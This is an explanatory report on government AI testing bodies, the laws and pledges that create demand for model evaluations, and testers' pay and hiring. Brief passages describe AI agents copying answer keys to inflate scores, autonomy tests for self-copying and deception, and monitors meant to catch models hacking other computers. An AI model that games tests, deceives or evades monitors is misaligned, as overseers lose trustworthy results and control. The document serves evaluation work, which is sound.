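# Government AI safety institutes, evaluation contracts and the demand for model-testing skills

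## What model evaluation is and which public bodies do it

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, reported as a result that other people can check. The models tested are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A frontier model is now usually a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text and code) with tools attached, such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 governments have tested them too, through a small number of public bodies, most of which began as "AI safety institutes". Several have since removed "safety" from their names but still test models.

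### The vocabulary of testing

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is a typical evaluation. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, developed it with the US government's testing centre and released it in October 2026. Many of the questions are about procedures that could produce either a useful or a dangerous substance. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they were right about half the time, while the best scored roughly 67%. It also found that models often recognised that a question was open to misuse but answered it anyway. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill being tested.

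Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. A red-teamer might hide a request for a nerve-agent recipe inside a short story, or spread it over ten innocent-looking questions. They then record whether the model gives the answer its safeguards should block.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and surrounding software to get a model's best performance on a test. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a plain chat window may pass once the tester gives it a command line and several attempts. Poor elicitation can therefore lead testers to report that a model lacks a capability it has.

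In an uplift study, experimenters compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They might split novices into two groups, give one access to a model, and see how far each group gets with a laboratory procedure. The scores Scale reported for DualChem measure how well models perform. They are only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice who gets a correct answer from a model may still be unable to carry out the procedure.

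Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, usually with access that the developer grants. When the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Testers can use these methods to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its safeguards. For cyber-attacks, a capability test measures whether the model can break into a practice network. A propensity test measures whether it would attack a machine outside the exercise without being asked. A safeguard test measures whether a filter stops an ordinary user who asks for help with a break-in. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others, so it matters which one a tester has in mind.

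The tests also need different set-ups. According to CAISI, developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals would otherwise hide what the models can do. To test the safeguards themselves, the tester needs the model as customers will get it. Propensity is harder to test, because someone has to build a situation in which the unwanted behaviour could plausibly occur and then see whether it does. It can also distort the other measurements. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) may find the answer key and copy it, in which case its high score is evidence of a tendency to cheat and only weak evidence of skill. This problem is common enough that the US centre has published a research blog post about it, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*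 page.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government announced the first public testing body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce within months. In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth (2024), the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, named two results of the summit in *AI Safety Institute*. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission.

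By February 2024 the institute had started pre-deployment testing, and Hogarth set out four areas for it:

- misuse, which meant chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks;
- the effects of AI systems on individuals and society;
- autonomous systems, including whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI;
- safeguards, and how well they stand up to people trying to get round them.

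He titled the part of his report on this programme "Effective empiricism" and printed endorsements from the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An endorsement from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more surprising because he was a well-known sceptic about catastrophic risk. LeCun hoped the institute would bring hard data to a field "currently rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that it should be measured. This partly explains why testing, among the many things a government could have done about AI in 2023, got support so quickly.

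The institute, abbreviated to UK AISI under both names, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers presented the change as a turn towards security and crime risks, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and away from free speech. The research programme changed less than the name did. Its research areas now include cyber misuse and safeguards, but also the alignment of AI systems (how reliably they behave as intended), the control of systems that might be misaligned, autonomy, AI's influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. That list includes most of Hogarth's four areas. It also now has separate entries for alignment and control, which have at least as much to do with the older idea of AI safety as with national security.

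UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power over developers, and no statute obliges a company to hand over a model. It gets pre-deployment access by collaborating with the companies, nine of which promised it at Bletchley. A developer that disliked the institute's methods could in principle offer less access next time, and testers have to keep that in mind.

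### The United States

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies also took part voluntarily.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged CAISI's main role "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. NIST's consortium of outside organisations,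 which had grown to about 280 members, dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Even so, the emphasis shifted. NIST now gives the centre three tasks. The first is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The second is to assess how capable foreign adversaries' AI systems are, how widely people adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors or serve as channels of foreign influence. The third is to represent American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation. The first task is similar to what British testers do. The other two belong to economic and strategic competition, and the third would be unusual for a body that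 saw itself purely as a laboratory.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 shifted model evaluation further towards the security agencies. It provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under it. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order expressly rules out reading any of its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The American system therefore still depends on developers' consent. Developers that take part are asked to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the same director sets the threshold and applies it, with no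 outsider able to catch mistakes. The objection seems fair for any test, and especially for a classified one, because others can treat a result as evidence only if they can check it.

In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The halt may not have covered everything at first, because NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the report appeared. But by November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

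On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. As part of this change, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. AI researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human abilities. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order instead defines SI as the same technologies that federal law already covers under "artificial intelligence", so the new name alone did not change the center's remit.

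The centre appears to have moved closer to the White House that autumn. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the change. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and funding.

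### The European Union and other countries

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the bodies in London and Washington, the office is part of a regulator. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and impose fines. A developer that refuses can therefore face legal consequences. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them.

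Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to a university research centre that May, and Canada and South Korea launched institutes in November. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also abbreviated CAISI, which can be confusing in documents from 2025. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. All of these bodies do research, testing and advice, and none can compel a developer to submit a model.

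The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Some had no institute yet and sent another office with a similar task. The network's mission statement described the members as "technical organisations" that would advance AI safety and help governments and the public understand the risks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

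A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Officials cited long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents along with questions the members have not settled. The network can share methods, but it has no authority over companies or its own members.

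By 2025, "safety" had become a politically loaded word, at least in Washington. Governments that disagreed about how much to regulate AI could continue comparing test methods under the more neutral heading of "measurement".

### The question for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is empirical, which means researchers experiment on existing models. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then count how often attackers get round the training. Other work is mathematical or conceptual. A researcher might try to prove under what conditions an idealised agent would allow people to switch it off, without running experiments on any model.

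A public testing body has an obvious use for the first kind, because it needs people who can build a test, run it on next month's model and report a number with some idea of the error. A theorem about idealised agents may be more important in the long run, but a minister can't use it to decide whether a given model is ready for release. The institutes have always done more than testing. Hogarth promised "foundational AI safety research" as early as February 2024, though he described its purpose as developing further tools for measuring AI systems and their risks.

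Governments could plausibly have changed the field by asking for test results, which would have created jobs, contracts and grants for people who could produce them and drawn researchers towards work on language models. Timing alone cannot show whether this happened or how much of the movement public demand caused. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months before the UK announced its taskforce, and researchers were already evaluating language models by then. Capable models that anyone could experiment on would have attracted many of them without any government involvement. Public demand may have added a lot to that attraction or very little, and finding out requires examining funding and hiring as well as the research.

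## How laws and voluntary agreements created demand for test results

Political concern about an AI risk creates paid work when someone has to produce evidence about it. Suppose ministers fear that a chatbot could help a novice make a nerve agent. If a law, code or company pledge requires a developer or public agency to show how serious that risk is in a particular model, that organisation needs people who can run the tests or check the records. Many statements of AI principles name a risk without requiring evidence, and they create almost no work for testers.

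The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet those duties. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before putting a model on the market, they must decide whether each risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office.

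To make that decision, the company has to test the model under conditions set out in an appendix. Testers should have, for example, a relevant PhD, a published test method or three years' work in the field. The company must give them adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, along with computing power and engineering support. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as a likely misuser could. The drafters considered 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, so testing for a risk named in the code, such as chemical weapons, takes a team of specialists about a month.

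The code also lets companies draw on research that is not tied to any one model. But these conditions on staff, access and time apply to model evaluations, so that is where a company has to spend money. (Whether policy should lean so heavily on this kind of evidence is itself in dispute.)

Different instruments give the work to different people:

- Government testers examine a model themselves, which takes hands-on skill with models and often knowledge of weapons or hacking.
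- Developers test their own models and write up the results. Researchers and engineers run the tests, while lawyers and policy staff turn the results into documents.
- Outside evaluators run their own tests on a developer's model. They need the same hands-on skills as government testers.
- Auditors check whether a company's controls and procedures work and meet a standard. They read policies and logs and interview staff, so they need a background in audit, law or information security more than skill at getting a model to misbehave.

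### Governments that test models themselves

At Bletchley in November 2023, AI companies committed to testing for risks to national security, safety and society. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak had argued that governments should not leave companies to assess themselves. The commitments included no penalty for companies that backed out. The most immediate effect was that the British government, which had promised tests, needed people to run them.

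In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI expanded a programme that had already completed more than 40 evaluations. They cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. It said in its notice that evaluators from across government may take part and that some testing can happen in classified environments. Evaluators may therefore need a security clearance as well as technical skill.

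The White House then nearly asked for more. In May 2026 it had an order on pre-release review ready and had invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the event after overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. In the order's opening lines, he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

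The shorter window of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the European drafters thought appropriate for most evaluations. That gives testers time for one proper round of tests but hardly any for a second round after the developer makes changes.

It is hard to say what the American tests measure beyond "advanced cyber capabilities". An official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News later reported that the White House had not released the framework, which it had finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outside researchers can't design tests to meet the framework's standard without seeing it, though companies may know what evidence the government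 wants.

None of these agreements lets a government stop a release, but a bad test result warns officials and gives the developer a reason to fix the model.

### Developers that test and document their own models

The United States once required developers to report test results to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to impose this requirement on companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. No model at the time was thought to have used that much. These companies had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, so that the results would be easier to compare.

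Trump revoked the executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but had not finalised it. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived because they rested on the companies' consent, so voluntary demand for test results outlasted the compulsory demand created by the order.

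The EU's version is a law, so it is harder to undo. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming). They may use their own staff for this. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its enforcement measures include model recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

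The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92, either when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may ask for access through the model's programming interface or for the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has put some evaluation work out to tender.

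Few companies owe these duties so far. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 would, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to adjust it so that the duties would stay with the most advanced developers. European demand for testers could therefore grow a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where the Commission sets the threshold.

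California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on public disclosure. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, its main provisions require certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. When the largest developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators. A company can lawfully report that it involved none, but it still needs a risk assessment to summarise, which for a capable model will usually require testing.

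New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, resembles SB 53. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Both laws create more work for people who write and check documents than for people who test models.

### Rules that call for outside evaluators

Early commitments to outside testing were loose. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, but they did not say who the external testers would be. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate". Either promise could lead a company to hire an evaluator, but a company could keep both with little outside testing.

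The first draft of the European Code of Practice called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the final Code, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

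One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of last year's flagship might qualify, but a new flagship that beats its predecessor on those benchmarks generally will not. Claiming the exemption still takes some testing, because the company needs the benchmark scores.

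The code is lenient about older reference models. A company can use a model that was already on the market when the Commission published the code, even if it never went through the full assessment, provided the company understands the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Later models can be used as reference models only after a full assessment has found their risks acceptable.

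The other exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

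This obligation is real but weak. The clause gives no figure for the extra uncertainty, so a cautious company might delay a release while a hurried one might only add a paragraph to its report. The obligation also weakens when evaluators are scarce, which is when their work would be most valuable. The code is also voluntary, so developers can choose another way to comply with the Act.

The code is stricter about who counts as independent. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. An ordinary fee probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from a single developer would have trouble meeting the definition. Companies also may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise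 a developer could learn the questions and train a later model to pass the tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much earlier access to their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and, with enough access, could examine models during training or internal use, which evaluators who receive a model a few weeks before release can't do. The value of the pledges will depend on what the evaluators may see and publish, and on whether a company can remove them.

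Six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom signed an executive order that took up the same idea. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that he gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend whether to place state-approved reviewers on site at frontier companies. The agency also had to consider independent checks on safety frameworks and risk assessments, and a government-verified "kill switch".

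### Rules that call for auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave outside auditors a prominent role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will then check it again, and a committee of the board will receive the reports.

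The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's call for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The "or" matters a good deal for who gets hired, because a company could satisfy the wording with either an audit or an evaluation. If a company has a monitor that should catch a model trying to break into another computer, an auditor can confirm that the monitor exists, that staff read its alerts and that somebody follows them up. Finding out whether the monitor catches clever attacks requires staging them, which is red-teaming. The conventional audit will often be easier to arrange.

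According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, wrote about a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the June order, under which the government would examine models itself, towards what Trump called "self-policing". That would move some of the demand for testers from the federal government to private firms.

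California has begun by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state, and SB 813 creates an optional higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit under both laws assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This is ordinary audit work, although an auditor might commission model tests to support it.

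Mondaq's account also suggests that existing assurance firms will be well placed. Licensed accountants automatically meet some of the independence and reporting requirements, and SB 813 lets companies reuse suitable parts of audits they have already bought under established standards for AI management or information security. But an organisation that wants the higher tier must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing metrics, which gives specialist evaluators a chance to compete. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was materially responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months.

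Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, but the risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers don't yet know how much protection that offers. A developer that expects to be in court may decide an audit is worth the price, and investors may start to ask for audits too.

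Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not let industry "grade its own homework", much as Sunak had said three years earlier. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. He thought it applied strict standards according to model size without enough regard to where companies used the systems.

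Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will have to pay for one every year whether or not they fear a lawsuit. California has also begun to require audits with a narrower purpose. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Such an audit might include long test conversations in which the tester plays a 13-year-old, so some of the demand for hands-on testing may come from outside frontier safety.

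### What had taken effect by December 2026

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | No | Internal and external security tests before release |
| US executive order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Yes, while in force | Developers' red-teaming results, reported to government |
| Bletchley testing commitments | November 2023 | No | Government tests before and after release |
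| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | No | Developers' risk assessments, with outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | No | Government tests before and after release |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Yes | Developers' evaluations and adversarial tests; the Commission can run its own |
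| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | No, but one way to comply with the Act | Developers' tests plus independent external evaluations, with two exemptions |
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks and risk summaries; incident reports |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | No | Government tests before and after release |
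| US executive order 14409 | June 2026 | Not for developers | Classified government tests of cyber capabilities |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | For auditors; audits themselves are optional | Audits of internal controls against state law |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | September 2026 | No | Assessment by evaluators embedded in the company |
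| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Outside assessment of controls, monitoring and detection |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Yes | Published safety plans; incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yes | Annual independent audits |

By December 2026 the AI Act's duties and SB 53 were the only binding rules in the table in force for frontier developers. Both left most of the testing to the developers. A company could comply with either without hiring an outside evaluator, although the AI Office could still decide to test its model. Government tests in Britain and the United States were well established, but they depended on companies' consent. Laws had therefore done more to make developers test and document their models than to create a guaranteed market for outside evaluators.

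The large companies were red-teaming their models before any of these rules applied, partly because a model that embarrasses or endangers its users is bad for business. The AI Act probably affected the rigour and paperwork of their tests more than whether they tested at all. It may have mattered more for companies with weaker safety teams, which would otherwise have had less reason to hire testers.

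The newer American arrangements were mostly promises. The accord's signatories had agreed to develop common standards, but nobody outside the companies could compel them to appoint an auditor. Nobody outside could enforce the pledges on embedded evaluators either. California was due to open its register of auditors during 2027 (Mondaq's account gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline), between one and two years before registration becomes compulsory. New York's main duties were weeks from taking effect, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois were more than a year away.

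## How governments hire and pay model testers

The British government promised to test frontier models before it employed many people who could do so. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. By May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and it now has more than 100 technical staff. It hired them at salaries far below what AI companies pay.

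The US centre competes for the same people with much less money. By the autumn of 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

### How many testers Britain has

The taskforce that became UK AISI first measured its progress by its team's combined years of experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the department's only frontier researcher had 3 years' experience when Hogarth arrived in June, and that eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years between them. At the end of October, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) put the total at 150 years.

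These figures are hard to interpret. Fifty years of combined experience could mean 25 people with two years each or five people with ten, and those two teams could not run the same testing programme. The taskforce also didn't explain how it counted part-timers, which matters because its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford.

Adding up years of experience also rewards seniority over skill. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, was 25 in May 2026 and would have added little to the total. His team had recently taken only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth was cautious about this measure ("If this is our metric"), and by May 2024 he was counting researchers instead.

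The New York Times reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees. But on its *About* page, AISI claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the total must be higher. The newspaper may have reported the technical figure as the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that bodies like AISI have one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need another 10 to 17 people, and policy staff could add more.

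### British pay

UK AISI pays its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a large "technical allowance". The table shows the rates in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, an AI Security Institute job advertisement that closed in July 2026. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension, and the last column shows this amount.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Pension contribution |
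|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | About £21,600 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half the salary. It lets the institute pay testers more without raising the base pay of other civil servants at the same grade. It also reduces pension costs, because employer contributions are based only on base pay. A contribution on the full £145,000 would cost about £42,000 a year, nearly twice as much. Someone who moves from level 6 to level 7 gains between £10,000 and £20,000 in salary but gets no increase in employer pension contributions, because the base stays the same.

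The allowance can also shrink when the base rises. In a 2025 advertisement reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, level 3 had a base of £35,720 but the same total range of £65,000 to £75,000. The base had therefore risen by £4,130 a year later, and new recruits at that level got a larger pension contribution but no more cash.

UK AISI's salaries are high for public research in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post for an offensive security researcher in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a demanding form of security clearance. UK AISI's lowest salary is more than £13,000 above the top of that range.

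AI companies pay far more. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up packages worth millions of dollars to work there, where everyone except senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Shares can make up much of a company package, so comparing salaries alone understates the gap. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion.

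The institute could probably afford to pay more. If 100 technical staff all earned the top salary, their pay and pension contributions would come to about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of its £66 million annual budget. The rest has to cover costs such as other staff, payroll taxes, computing and grants, but it would leave room for some increases. The obstacle is more likely to be political, because a tester on £300,000, a modest salary at a leading AI company, would earn far more than the prime minister.

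### What governments offer besides money

UK AISI recruits with benefits other than pay. Its advertisement offers pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing power, and freedom to follow research ideas without pressure to ship a product. Staff also get opportunities to publish and five days a year for learning and development.

Access to unreleased models is probably the strongest of these for someone who wants to test them. Academics usually have to wait for the public release and test the version that customers get. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The New York Times reported. Testers there could study questions that almost nobody else outside Anthropic could, and the institute released its findings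 six days after the company announced the model.

UK AISI's researchers still see less than company employees do. According to the same report, they do not learn how developers trained the leading models. The institute also keeps much of its work private, which limits what researchers can publish under their own names. Its jobs would become less attractive if a developer cut back the access it voluntarily provides.

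Some people take the job for a few years as a "tour of duty". Low pay is easier to accept when they can return to industry later, but the institute has to keep replacing people who know its tests and the weaknesses of particular models.

The selection process is fairly open to self-taught candidates and others without conventional careers. In one advertisement, the AI Security Institute described technical proficiency tests and conversations with staff, including non-technical staff. It welcomed a computer science degree or a first-author conference paper but required neither. It put more weight on signs of ability such as independent research, a place on an AI safety fellowship or olympiad-level results in mathematics.

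### Clearance, nationality and temporary staff

Security vetting further limits who the institutes can hire. All successful candidates at UK AISI need a criminal record check and baseline personnel clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The security engineering post in the pay table requires a higher level, Security Check clearance. Candidates for that level should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The institute sponsors the application, so candidates do not need clearance beforehand.

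The rules on nationality are looser. UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality and encourages them to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's standard requirements. Davies, for instance, is American. But an engineer who has lived in San Francisco for the past five years could meet the nationality rule and still have trouble with the residence rule for a post that needs the higher clearance. The residence rule applies "normally", which leaves some room for exceptions.

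The American rule is simpler and stricter. The US centre employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. This excludes many otherwise obvious candidates, including foreign researchers already at American AI companies. Staff work in person at offices in Washington and San Francisco.

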